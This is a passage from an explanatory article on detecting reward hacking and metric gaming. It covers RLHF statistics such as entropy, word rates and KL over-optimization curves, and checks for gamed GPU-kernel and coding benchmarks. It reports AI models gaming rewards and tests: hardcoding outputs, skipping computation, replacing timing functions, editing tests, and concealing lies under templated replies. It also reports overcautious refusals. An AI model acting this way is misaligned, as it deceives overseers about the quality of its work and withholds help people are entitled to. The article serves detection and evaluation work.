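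A steep fall in entropy suggests that the model has narrowed its output to a few patterns that receive high reward. Entropy also falls when a model learns a task properly. A model that has learned to add should assign almost all its probability to one next digit, so entropy is more informative for stories than for arithmetic. Unlike the measures above, calculating entropy requires the model's probabilities, which outside users of a chatbot often can't see.

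### Stories written for a rubric

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used several of these statistics together in an experiment on creative writing, reported in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, to write short stories. No program can check whether a story is good, so they had a language model judge each one against a rubric of 13 criteria, such as plot coherence and natural dialogue.

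The paper compares two ways of turning these judgements into a reward. Under Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), an existing method, the judge gives each story a score on the whole rubric. Under RcRL, the paper's own method, the judge compares pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. The reward starts with a single criterion and gains another every 100 training steps, with the newest always carrying half the weight. This is meant to change the target before the model learns to exploit it.

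With RaR, the training reward rose steadily to near its maximum, but the quality of the stories did not consistently improve. The table compares the resulting models. The entropy ratio is entropy at the end of training divided by entropy at the start. GPT-5.2 judged which stories won.

| Model | Repetition score | Entropy ratio | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.51 | – | – |
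| Trained with RaR | 13.58 | 0.73 | 57.5% |
| Trained with RcRL | 7.52 | 0.93 | 73.9% |

The repetition score counts repeated n-grams. It comes from a separate tool, Paech's slop-score, so its scale may differ from that of the rate defined above. RaR raised the score by 18% and RcRL lowered it by 35%. Motwani and colleagues also found non-English tokens in some of the RaR stories. In their example, a sentence about a reporter has a stray fragment where a length of time should be. A count of scripts and symbols could flag such stories.

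The repetition scores alone are modest evidence of gaming, because there is only one score per model and no indication of how much it varies between training runs. The RaR model also won more than half of its comparisons with the starting model, so it had become somewhat better as well as more repetitive. A low repetition score does not prove that RcRL's stories are good, since a dull story need not repeat itself. More direct evidence of their quality is that three professional annotators preferred them to the starting model's stories in 70.5% of comparisons.

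### Particular words and stock openings

Sometimes a gaming strategy involves a word that a team can count directly:

word rate = responses that contain the word / all responses

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes chat models trained to earn "love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a message. The starting model used "bye" in 0.72% of its messages, a moderately optimized version in 2%, and a strongly optimized version in 2.8%. In some cases the strongly optimized version said "bye" on every turn. Both optimized versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the starting model. Users tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the models had learned to end conversations.

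The training data already contained a warning sign, because messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Before training starts, a team can run the same comparison for every common word and log the words most strongly associated with the reward. Use of "bye" could also rise without gaming if more users are saying goodbye. Counting the word only in replies to messages without a farewell would remove most of those cases.

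Some ways of gaming a reward show up in the first few words of a response. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of reward hacking in which an overcautious model begins its replies with "I'm sorry, I cannot". A reward model that penalizes harmful answers more than unhelpful ones can encourage this. Some of the examples concern suicide or violence, where caution may be right, so a team should count refusals on a fixed set of questions it knows are harmless.

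A program can also look for a stock opening without knowing the words in advance:

top-opening share = responses with the most common opening / all responses

This would have detected repeated phrasing in a study of lie detectors. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained models on conversations in which an assistant can disclose or conceal sensitive information. After training, the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began nearly every reply with "Unfortunately". It usually continued with "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", followed later by "However".

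Many of these replies were truthful. Honest answers in this dataset often deliver bad news, so some naturally begin with "Unfortunately". Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a style that earned a high reward regardless of content. The opening therefore reveals a template but doesn't show whether a particular reply is a lie. The Llama models in the study had milder habits, such as opening with "Certainly".

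The researchers found the pattern by prompting an LLM judge, GPT-4o, to score batches of replies for odd tokens and templated style and to summarize any patterns. Once an opening has been identified this way, a simple count can track it through every later training run. A high share can also occur without gaming, since most answers to yes-or-no questions begin with one of two words.

### OpenAI's goblins

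A word count can also reveal a training problem nobody was looking for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how its models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for the check to include them. It might well have omitted them otherwise, since complaints about an overfamiliar tone gave no reason to count those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

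OpenAI did not find these figures especially alarming at the time. A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, which may still be very few if the word was rare before, and a single mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless. OpenAI found the cause only months later, when it investigated again after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

This time the investigators split the count by personality, a setting that let users choose ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often as other responses. If the word had just become fashionable on the internet, the increase should have been more even across personalities.

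An overall count can dilute this kind of concentration. Suppose a word starts out equally common everywhere, then becomes 20 times as common in 2.5% of responses and stays the same in the rest. Its overall rate rises by only 48%. Splitting the count by user setting, task type or language takes almost no extra work and makes such a jump obvious.

The split suggested that training for the Nerdy personality was responsible. OpenAI's developers had written a reward to encourage a playful, nerdy style. They used Codex, the company's programming agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward scored the outputs with creature words higher. This resembles a test with paired probes, except that the outputs could also differ in other ways. Some of the advantage may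 have come from a generally playful style that often included creatures.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training, found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, and concluded that the habit had spread from one condition to the other. Fine-tuning can reinforce such a habit. When a rewarded style includes a verbal tic, the tic appears in more rollouts, and developers may then fine-tune the model to imitate those rollouts. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

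OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause, so it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the words in Codex.

The investigators also looked for related words. They found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were part of the same habit, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A program could have produced the list of candidates by ranking every word by how much its rate had changed between model versions, but a person would still have had to read the examples to rule out "frog".

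### Divergence from the starting model

Each of the statistics above measures one feature of the text. Developers also track a more general quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from that of the model it started as:

KL = average of log(P_trained / P_start)

Here P_trained and P_start are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to the same response, and the average is over responses written by the trained model. If the trained model typically gives its own responses eight times the probability that the starting model gives them, the KL is log 8, or about 2.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

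A high KL is a warning because a reward model learns from examples, most of which resemble the starting model's output. As the trained model moves away from those examples, the reward model is more likely to make mistakes that training can exploit. But KL also rises when a model learns a new skill, a new language or a better format, so a team can't use a high value to identify a particular gaming strategy.

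A low KL doesn't prove good behaviour either. If the share of responses containing "goblin" rises by 175%, from 0.1% to 0.275%, the change can add as little as 0.001 nats to the KL. For comparison, generating two responses and always keeping the one with the higher score produces a KL of about 0.19 nats. A word count would clearly show the increase in "goblin".

The result also depends on the choice of reference model. Developers often measure KL from the model as it was after fine-tuning, so any habit acquired during fine-tuning, such as the goblins in GPT-5.5's data, is already in the reference and adds nothing to the KL.

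### Over-optimization curves

The best-known use of KL is to show how true quality rises and then falls as a model is optimized against an imperfect reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured these curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, optimized language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

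They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL for best-of-n follows from a formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL, they found that these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

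R is the improvement over the starting model. The constant α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Both depend on the reward model and its training data. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the improvement is gone at twice that value, which means four times the KL. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at a KL of 6.25 and the improvement is gone at 25. The best-of-n curve, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, also fit new data up to n = 60,000.

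The same experiments showed that KL is a poor way to compare training methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the model and to over-optimize it, so a KL value that indicates over-optimization in one method can be harmless in the other. Gao and colleagues also noted that some changes to a model raise its KL without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. Penalizing KL during training didn't help in their setup, where it had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

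Their experiments left open exactly how the curves depend on the amount of preference data, meaning comparisons in which somebody has marked the better of two responses. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed this question. In a simplified model where the quality of responses follows a normal distribution, they proved an upper limit on the true improvement:

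improvement ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the maximum KL allowed in training, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of quality, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A small K limits improvement because the model must stay close to its starting point. A small M limits it because M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and provide no information about the quality of any others. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), increasing it further can't raise the limit on improvement, even if the proxy score keeps climbing.

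Because of the logarithm, adding data helps slowly. The experiments increased M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If improvement were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by about 40%, and the KL worth using would roughly double. The measurements fitted this pattern well. For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish it from √(log M) for that proxy. When the preferences had no noise, the square root fitted better for the larger proxies.

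Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. They tested best-of-n and a method that reweights existing responses, but they didn't test a model trained with reinforcement learning. Their result is therefore good evidence that a sensible KL budget grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, but it doesn't give the right budget for a particular training run.

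Other recent work, some of it covered in the survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, has found the same rise and fall in different settings. Methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, can over-optimize before completing one pass through their data. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimization, but each round brings a smaller gain. Reward models that reason before giving a score do better on validation tests, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers train a model against them. In the story-writing experiment by Motwani and colleagues, models trained on a single criterion kept improving on that criterion, while the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 steps.

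Length and KL can help a team interpret such a curve, but neither locates the peak. Longer answers may be padded, but the extra words may also be useful. A rise in KL shows that the model has changed, not whether it has improved. Hollinsworth and colleagues held the KL of their training runs close to 0.15, yet with the strictest lie detector the share of undetected lies ranged from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The larger models already lied less before reinforcement learning, which explains part of the difference.

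Von Csefalvay warns that a KL penalty may fail to prevent gaming when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare. A model can then gain a lot of reward from a few responses that the reward model badly overrates, while its KL stays low.

Finding the peak requires measuring quality directly. A team can ask people to rate responses from several checkpoints saved during training, then use the KL at which the ratings stop improving as a warning level for similar runs. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the peak came at almost the same KL for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the warning level may also apply to models of other sizes. A new training method, reward model or set of preference data can move the peak, and the team would then need new ratings.

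## Checks on code, timings and files in programming tasks

A program provides more evidence than a story or an answer because a team can run it, time it, and compare the files on disk before and after an agent worked on them. The usual metrics are the pass rate, which is the share of tests or tasks the code passes, and the speedup, which is the old running time divided by the new one. Each reduces the evidence to a single number that can rise without the code getting better.

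METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

Suppose 70 of 100 attempts pass, and 20 of those passes involved cheating. The pass rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if evaluators discard the 20 attempts. Evaluators can't calculate the last two figures from the test results alone, because the results don't show which passes involved cheating.

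GSO is a benchmark in which models try to speed up real software projects. Shetty and Jain (2025) estimated that 18% of attempts exploited the benchmark and still passed its correctness tests. Some fitted the code to the test data, for example, and others deleted features. Shetty and Jain identified these attempts with an LLM judge, which compared each model's changes with an expert's and decided by majority vote over several runs. Most of the checks below don't need this kind of judgement, but each covers a narrower range of behaviour.

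### The hardware speed limit

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model some code written with PyTorch, a standard AI library, and asks for a faster kernel that produces the same output. A kernel that skips part of the computation can look very fast. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* therefore recommends comparing each measured time with the shortest time the hardware would allow:

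minimum time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second)

The formula takes the larger of the two because a processor can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower activity sets the limit. The lab's example multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an Nvidia H100, with the numbers in BF16, a format that uses two bytes per number:

- Arithmetic: each of the 4096² entries in the result needs about 4096 multiplications and 4096 additions. That makes 2 × 4096³ operations, or about 137 GFLOP (137 billion). At the chip's peak of 990 TFLOP/s (990 trillion operations per second), they take at least 0.138 ms.
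- Memory traffic: the kernel has to read two matrices and write one, which is 3 × 4096² × 2 bytes, or about 96 MB. At 3.35 TB per second, this takes at least 0.029 ms.

The limit is therefore 0.138 ms. If a kernel appears to run faster, it has left out some of the work or the measurement is faulty.

Suppose the existing kernel takes 0.20 ms and a new one takes 0.10 ms. The twofold speedup would not look suspicious by itself, but finishing this multiplication in 0.10 ms would require about 1,380 TFLOP/s, well above the chip's peak.

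The speed limit restricts how large a false speedup can be, but smaller ones can pass. If a kernel that does all the work needs 0.18 ms, one that skips some of it and takes 0.15 ms raises no alarm. Most good kernels are slower than the limit, because the calculation assumes that every arithmetic unit stays busy, that starting the kernel takes no time, and that each number crosses the main memory connection only once. The lab therefore advises a closer look at times very near the limit too.

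### Honest kernels below the limit

An honest kernel can beat the calculated limit if the calculation assumes more work than the task requires. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, left eight KernelBench problems out of their evaluation because ordinary algebra removes most of the computation. One of these problems multiplies an input x by a matrix of weights W and then adds up each row of the result. Apart from a constant factor, the answer is:

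Σⱼ (xWᵀ)ⱼ = x · (Σⱼ Wⱼ)

The left side requires a full matrix multiplication. The right side adds up the rows of W first and then multiplies x by the resulting vector. With the matrix sizes and hardware of the earlier example, that reduces the arithmetic from 137 billion operations to about 50 million. Reading the two matrices then takes longer than the arithmetic, and the computation could finish in about 0.02 ms, far below the original limit of 0.138 ms.

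This kernel would be useful to someone who only needs the answer. Tam and colleagues excluded the problem because they wanted to compare agents on writing kernels, and the result would have depended mainly on noticing the shortcut. They also excluded three problems whose output is always zero or too close to zero for the benchmark to detect the difference, so a kernel that writes zeros passes without doing any of the intended work.

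Number formats can also cause false alarms. The chip does 16-bit arithmetic faster than 32-bit arithmetic, so a kernel that legitimately uses 16 bits can run faster than a limit calculated for 32 bits.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) automates the calculation for a benchmark of 235 problems drawn from 124 AI models. Its tool, SOLAR, runs the reference program to record its operations and the sizes of its arrays. It then uses rules from a lookup table to rewrite each operation in a standard index notation, and counts the arithmetic and memory traffic. If the table has no rule for an operation, a language model proposes one, and SOLAR adds it only after checking that it reproduces the original operation's results. Later calculations use the stored rule without calling the model again.

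SOLAR's limit depends on the sizes of arrays but not their values, so it doesn't account for shortcuts that exploit constant or repeated data. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the limit.

In the same measurements, speedup over the reference program was a poor measure of a kernel's quality, because it had almost no correlation with the kernel's distance from the hardware limit (r = 0.10 on logarithmic scales). A kernel could be ten times faster than the reference and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

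### How much each check removed

Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, combined the speed limit with two other checks. They ran agents based on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 on 59 KernelBench problems, with 40 attempts per problem. Some agents wrote ordinary kernel code, while others used μCUTLASS, a compact language that the team had designed for the purpose. Some also received guidance based on the speed limit. After the runs, the team applied three checks:

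- A speed-limit detector flagged any kernel that ran more than 10% faster than the limit. The margin allowed for measurement noise. The team calculated the limit for 16-bit arithmetic, which the agents were free to use.
- A library check read the log of every kernel that ran on the GPU and compared the names with those of known libraries. If every name matched, the agent had written no kernel of its own.
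- An LLM judge read the code, the reference program and a report of the work that the kernel should do. It labelled each attempt as having no issues, having minor issues, or gaming the benchmark.

The team kept attempts with minor issues, such as a kernel that would fail on an unusual memory layout, and removed the other flagged attempts. The table shows how leaving out a check changed the speedup over PyTorch (geometric mean across problems).

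| Agent | Speedup with all checks | Check left out | Speedup without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with μCUTLASS | 1.27 | Library check | 2.28 |
| GPT-5.2 with μCUTLASS | 2.85 | LLM judge | 5.34 |
| GPT-5.2 with μCUTLASS and speed-limit guidance | 2.79 | LLM judge | 3.57 |

The speed-limit detector rarely fired, because most gaming kernels were not fast enough to exceed the limit. The library check removed many more attempts, especially from the weakest model, but most of these were valid programs that gave the right answer. The team excluded them because it wanted to measure how well agents write kernels, and calling a library is a different skill. The LLM judge found most of the kernels that skipped the intended work. The deterministic speed limit still helped indirectly, because the report given to the judge listed the expected arithmetic and memory traffic.

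This division between the checks is approximate. When an attempt failed both the library check and the judge's review, the team counted it only under the library check. The paper also gives two causes for the inflation from 2.85 to 5.34, the absence of the judge in one place and the absence of the whole pipeline in another. The speed limits are based on reports from a language model, although the team cross-checked the limits against SOLAR.

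According to the paper's summary, the pipeline removed between 7 and 314 attempts per agent set-up. The upper figure may be too low, since a table in the same paper lists 345 library-only attempts for one set-up. Each set-up had up to 2,360 attempts (40 on each of 59 problems), so 345 would be only about 15% of them.

Such a small share can nearly double the average because the team reported the fastest accepted kernel for each problem, so one gamed attempt in 40 can determine a problem's result. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of being gamed, about a third of the problems would have at least one gamed attempt. In the actual runs, gamed attempts clustered because an agent that had found a shortcut tended to reuse it in later attempts. A team that selects the best of many attempts should therefore check the selected ones, even if the overall rate of gaming is low.

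Hari and colleagues also tried telling GPT-5-mini not to rely on libraries or game the benchmark. In one set-up, library-only attempts fell from 345 to 51, but attempts that the judge labelled as gaming rose from 50 to 95. Gaming rose in two of the four set-ups they tested and fell in the others. The instructions reduced library use but did not reliably reduce gaming, so the team still needed the checks.

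### Inputs the model did not expect

The LLM judge labelled over 100 attempts in each GPT-5.2 set-up as returning a constant or stored output. Running a kernel on different inputs can expose this behaviour without a judge. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that models exploited the narrow range of KernelBench's test data. They then ran kernels on different inputs at all three of the benchmark's difficulty levels.

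Their clearest example involves ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. KernelBench tested it on random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU doesn't change. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognized the size of the test input and returned the input as it was. The kernel passed the correctness test with a reported speedup of 374x. The speed-limit check would probably have flagged it as well, because a real ReLU has to read and write every number.

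Zhang and colleagues ran each kernel on the original test data and on the same data multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. A kernel had to give the right answer on all four versions. The negated version exposed the most failures, including those of kernels that worked only on positive numbers. The team changed the values but kept the sizes, because programmers have good reasons to write a kernel for one particular size.

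Some kernels failed on the new inputs because they used a numerically unstable formula, which is an ordinary mistake and not gaming. A kernel that fails is wrong either way, so the team can reject it without knowing the cause. Somebody would still have to read the failures to estimate how often a model games the benchmark.

The best model's average speedup fell from 1.43 under the standard evaluation to 0.88 under the new one, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. But most of this fall came from a slow baseline rather than gaming. The standard evaluation had timed PyTorch without TF32, a setting that makes matrix multiplication much faster on recent chips and takes one line of code to switch on. Any kernel that used TF32 therefore looked impressive by comparison.

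Correcting the baseline alone affected 21.2% of the 250 problems, the hidden tests alone affected 11.6%, and both affected 2.4%. On problems that combine several operations, the corrected baseline reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests reduced it only slightly further, to 0.85. The hidden tests made more difference on single operations, reducing the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. A slow baseline is therefore one of the first explanations to rule out when a speedup looks too good.

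After these corrections, 453 kernels still ran faster than PyTorch. Two LLM judges examined them independently and agreed that six were suspicious. A manual review confirmed gaming in four, less than 1% of the total, but this count excludes any shortcut that either judge missed. Zhang and colleagues also warn that models could learn to anticipate a fixed set of four transformations.

### Whether the written code is used

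A different way to game a kernel benchmark is to include a kernel that does nothing useful while a library does the work. Reachability analysis tests whether a program could ever call the code that the model wrote. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used it while training GPT-5 to write kernels. Their check has three steps:

1. Parse the program and list every kernel it defines.
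2. Start at the part of the program that the benchmark calls, and collect every name mentioned there. If a name refers to another function or class in the program, collect the names in that one too. Repeat until no new names appear.
3. Pass the program if at least one kernel is on the resulting list.

The analysis takes very little time because it never runs the program. But it shows only that some path of references leads to a kernel, and the program may not follow that path. The library check of Hari and colleagues is stricter in this respect because it uses a log of what ran. The table applies both checks to the six patterns that Tehrani and colleagues observed, assuming the program contains no other kernels.

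| What the program does | Reachability analysis | Log of kernels that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a library and defines no kernel | Alarm | Alarm |
| Defines a kernel but never mentions it again | Alarm | Alarm |
| Mentions the kernel only in a branch that never runs | No alarm | Alarm |
| Calls a library, then uses the kernel to copy the result | No alarm | No alarm |
| Uses the kernel to add zero or multiply by one | No alarm | No alarm |
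| Runs the kernel and discards its output | No alarm | No alarm |

Tehrani and colleagues gave the remaining cases to an LLM judge, which reviewed only programs that had passed the reachability analysis. Two further statistics could cover some of them more cheaply. The log of GPU activity also records how long each kernel took, so a team can calculate:

own-kernel share = time in kernels the model wrote / total GPU time

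If the library takes 0.95 ms and the copying kernel takes 0.05 ms, the kernel's share of the total time is 5%. A low share can be legitimate, since a good programmer may leave a large multiplication to the library and write a kernel for the rest.

To check whether a program discards its kernel's output, the team can rerun the program with that output overwritten with zeros. If the final result stays the same, the kernel probably contributed nothing. The test should use several inputs, because it could raise a false alarm if a legitimate kernel happens to output zeros.

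In the training runs by Tehrani and colleagues, a program that failed the reachability analysis received a reward of zero. This made the check part of the optimized metric, so training could reward a kernel that is called but does no useful work. Logging own-kernel share separately would have shown whether this was happening.

### Rules on the syntax tree

Reachability analysis relies on a syntax tree, which represents each definition, call and assignment in a program as a separate node. A team can use the same tree to enforce other rules. For example, if a rule forbids replacing the function that measures time, a check can search the tree only for assignments to that function's name. A text search for the name would also find comments and legitimate uses.

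Tam and colleagues inspect the syntax tree before they compile a kernel. They reject a program if it:

- defines no kernel of its own;
- leaves all the work to libraries or compilers;
- alters the timing functions, the reference program or the evaluation code;
- changes its input data in place;
- starts background work, or postpones work until after the timing ends.

Several of these are normal programming techniques. For instance, changing data in place saves memory, and background work can make a program more responsive. They are violations here because the benchmark reuses its inputs and because of how it measures time. A team that copied the rules into another project would get many false alarms.

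Even within one benchmark, a strict rule can exclude honest work. Lin and colleagues ban CUDA streams, which let a GPU run several operations at once, because agents had used them to keep some work from being timed. They accept that the ban also excludes some legitimate kernels, but argue that the large workloads in their benchmark gain little from streams.

Syntax rules cover only patterns that somebody has thought to forbid. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues address this limitation in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, which describes a system for kernel-writing competitions that people and AI agents enter together. The system, KernelGuard, starts with rules written by experts and a cautious version of the speed-limit check. An LLM judge then looks for other kinds of gaming, and its most confident findings become new rules, which take much less compute to run.

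In three competitions, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) before KernelGuard to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards. There was no control group, so other changes during the 32 days may have contributed. For example, the entrants might have changed, or some might have moved to strategies that nobody had yet detected.

### Changed files, tests and settings

An agent that works on a whole software project can edit the tests as well as the program. The simplest way to detect this is to compare file hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short fingerprint, and the chance that two different files share one is negligible. The team records the hashes of all test files and scoring scripts before the agent starts, calculates them again afterwards, and lists the differences. The team should also compare file names, since an agent could add or delete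 a file without changing the others.

A changed hash shows that a file is different but not how, and the change may be harmless, such as spacing adjusted by the automatic formatters many programmers use. A team can ignore such changes by parsing the file, removing comments and formatting, and hashing what remains. Tehrani and colleagues used the same kind of simplification to recognize kernels they had already evaluated.

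Counting edits gives more detail. Suppose a project has 120 tests, of which 114 pass and six fail, for a pass rate of 95%. An agent that deletes the six failing tests raises the pass rate to 100%. Three counts help distinguish this from other changes:

- The number of tests that ran drops from 120 to 114 if the agent deletes or disables the six.
- The number of assertions, the individual conditions that the tests check, drops if the agent keeps all 120 tests but removes conditions from them.
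- The number of existing tests edited rises if the agent changes the expected answers and leaves the other two counts alone.

Each count can also change for good reasons, such as when an agent removes a test for a feature the user no longer wants. A task that asks for new tests therefore needs a different baseline from one that asks for a small repair. The evaluators can also score the program against their own untouched copy of the tests. Edits to the agent's copy then can't raise the score, but the evaluators should still log them because they indicate what the agent tried to do.

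File hashes miss changes made only in memory. A running Python program, for example, can replace a function without changing any file. This matters for any metric that runs a model's code alongside its tests. In a training experiment discussed in a later section, a model overwrote its test function. To detect replaced timing functions, Lin and colleagues record the functions' memory addresses before a kernel runs and compare them afterwards. Similarly, Tam and colleagues record the settings that affect numerical precision and restore them before timing the reference program, so that a kernel can't gain a false speedup by slowing the reference down.

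In SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total. Of these, 259 did arithmetic at lower precision than the problem specified, another 134 replaced timing functions, and 100 hid work on streams that the timer did not record. The team used deterministic runtime checks together with an LLM judge and doesn't report separate totals, so we can't tell how many submissions the runtime checks alone would have caught.

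Whether the largest category counts as gaming also depends on the benchmark's rules. Hari and colleagues allowed agents to use lower precision, Tam and colleagues prohibited it, and Lin and colleagues accepted it only when the output stayed within tight error limits. A log of the number format can show that a kernel used 16-bit arithmetic, but not whether the rules allowed it.

### Tasks with no honest solution

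The checks so far look for signs of gaming in tasks that an agent could have solved honestly. Another approach is to set tasks with no honest solution, so that every pass is a violation. Shetty and Jain describe ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that does this with contradictory programming tasks.

For example, the instructions might ask for a function that returns the number of days in a month, while one of the tests expects February to have 30. A model that follows the instructions fails that test. To pass, it has to add a false special case, change the test, or interfere with the scoring. The pass rate, which is ambiguous on ordinary tasks, then measures gaming directly:

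violation rate = impossible tasks passed / impossible tasks attempted

The statistic doesn't require a judge or a list of known strategies, because it doesn't matter how the model passed. It therefore covers more strategies than the planted admin folder in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, which detects only agents that open the folder. But it misses a model that tries to cheat and fails, so the violation rate is a lower bound on attempted gaming.

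The contradiction between the instructions and the tests has to be obvious. If the instructions are vague, a model might reasonably treat the tests as the more precise statement of what the user wants, and passing them would be honest. The designers should therefore state that the written instructions take priority, and give the model a way to report a conflict. Someone should also confirm that each task is impossible, because an honest solution to a solvable task would count as a violation.

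Shetty and Jain object that contradictory tasks measure whether a model can exploit a bad specification, not whether it does so in real work. A model may cheat when no honest solution exists but solve ordinary problems properly. It might also detect that a task is contradictory and behave more carefully than it would on ordinary ones. The GSO tasks were realistic, but Shetty and Jain needed an LLM judge to decide which passes were gamed. Contradictory tasks avoid that uncertainty, but their violation rate doesn't carry over to ordinary tasks.

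The rate is more useful for comparing versions of the same model. A team can keep a fixed set of impossible tasks out of training and test every saved checkpoint on them. If the violation rate rises from 2% to 20% while the pass rate on ordinary tasks also improves, some of that improvement may be gaming. The team can then apply the file, timing and reachability checks to the ordinary tasks that only the newer checkpoint passes.

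## Companion measures in online products and public services

In the cases so far, an algorithm or an AI agent optimized the metric. When a product team or a public institution does it, the statistics that expose gaming come from ordinary records, such as visit logs, exam answers and ambulance arrival times.

### Controlled experiments and guardrail metrics

Large websites usually test a change with a controlled experiment, or A/B test. The company randomly assigns users to see either the existing version (the control) or the new one (the treatment), then compares the two groups. News, seasons and competitors affect both groups equally, so a difference between them comes either from the change or from chance. Companies run these tests because people are poor at predicting which changes will help. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that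 only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve.

A team usually picks one main metric, or a small set, to decide which version to keep. This is the optimized metric. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reports that most Microsoft teams compute hundreds of other metrics for each experiment. Some of these are guardrail metrics, which don't have to improve but must not get much worse. A common one is page load time. Almost any new feature slows a page slightly, so teams tolerate a small increase but generally not a large one.

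A guardrail metric is broader than a tripwire because it tracks something the company values, whatever might harm it. The same statistic can serve as both. For instance, if a team might raise revenue by filling a page with ads, load time is a reasonable tripwire for that strategy as well as a guardrail.

Finding no significant slowdown is weak evidence that a page is still fast, because a small experiment may miss one. A team can instead set the largest slowdown it would accept, called the non-inferiority margin, and require the data to rule out anything worse. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends also testing whether the guardrail metric has got worse at all. The table shows four hypothetical results with a margin of 20 milliseconds (ms).

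| Likely change in load time | Slowdown of 20 ms or more ruled out? | Slowdown detected? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to +6 ms | Yes | No | Launch |
| −12 to +28 ms | No | No | Collect more data |
| +3 to +13 ms | Yes | Yes | Reconsider the margin |
| +25 to +45 ms | No | Yes | Do not launch |

In the third row, the page is almost certainly slower, though by less than the margin. A team that ran only the first test would launch the feature, and ten such features could add 80 ms. Requiring a feature to pass both tests protects the team if the margin is too wide.

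### A search bug that raised revenue

The two main long-term goals for the managers of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, were a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search. During one experiment, a bug gave users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

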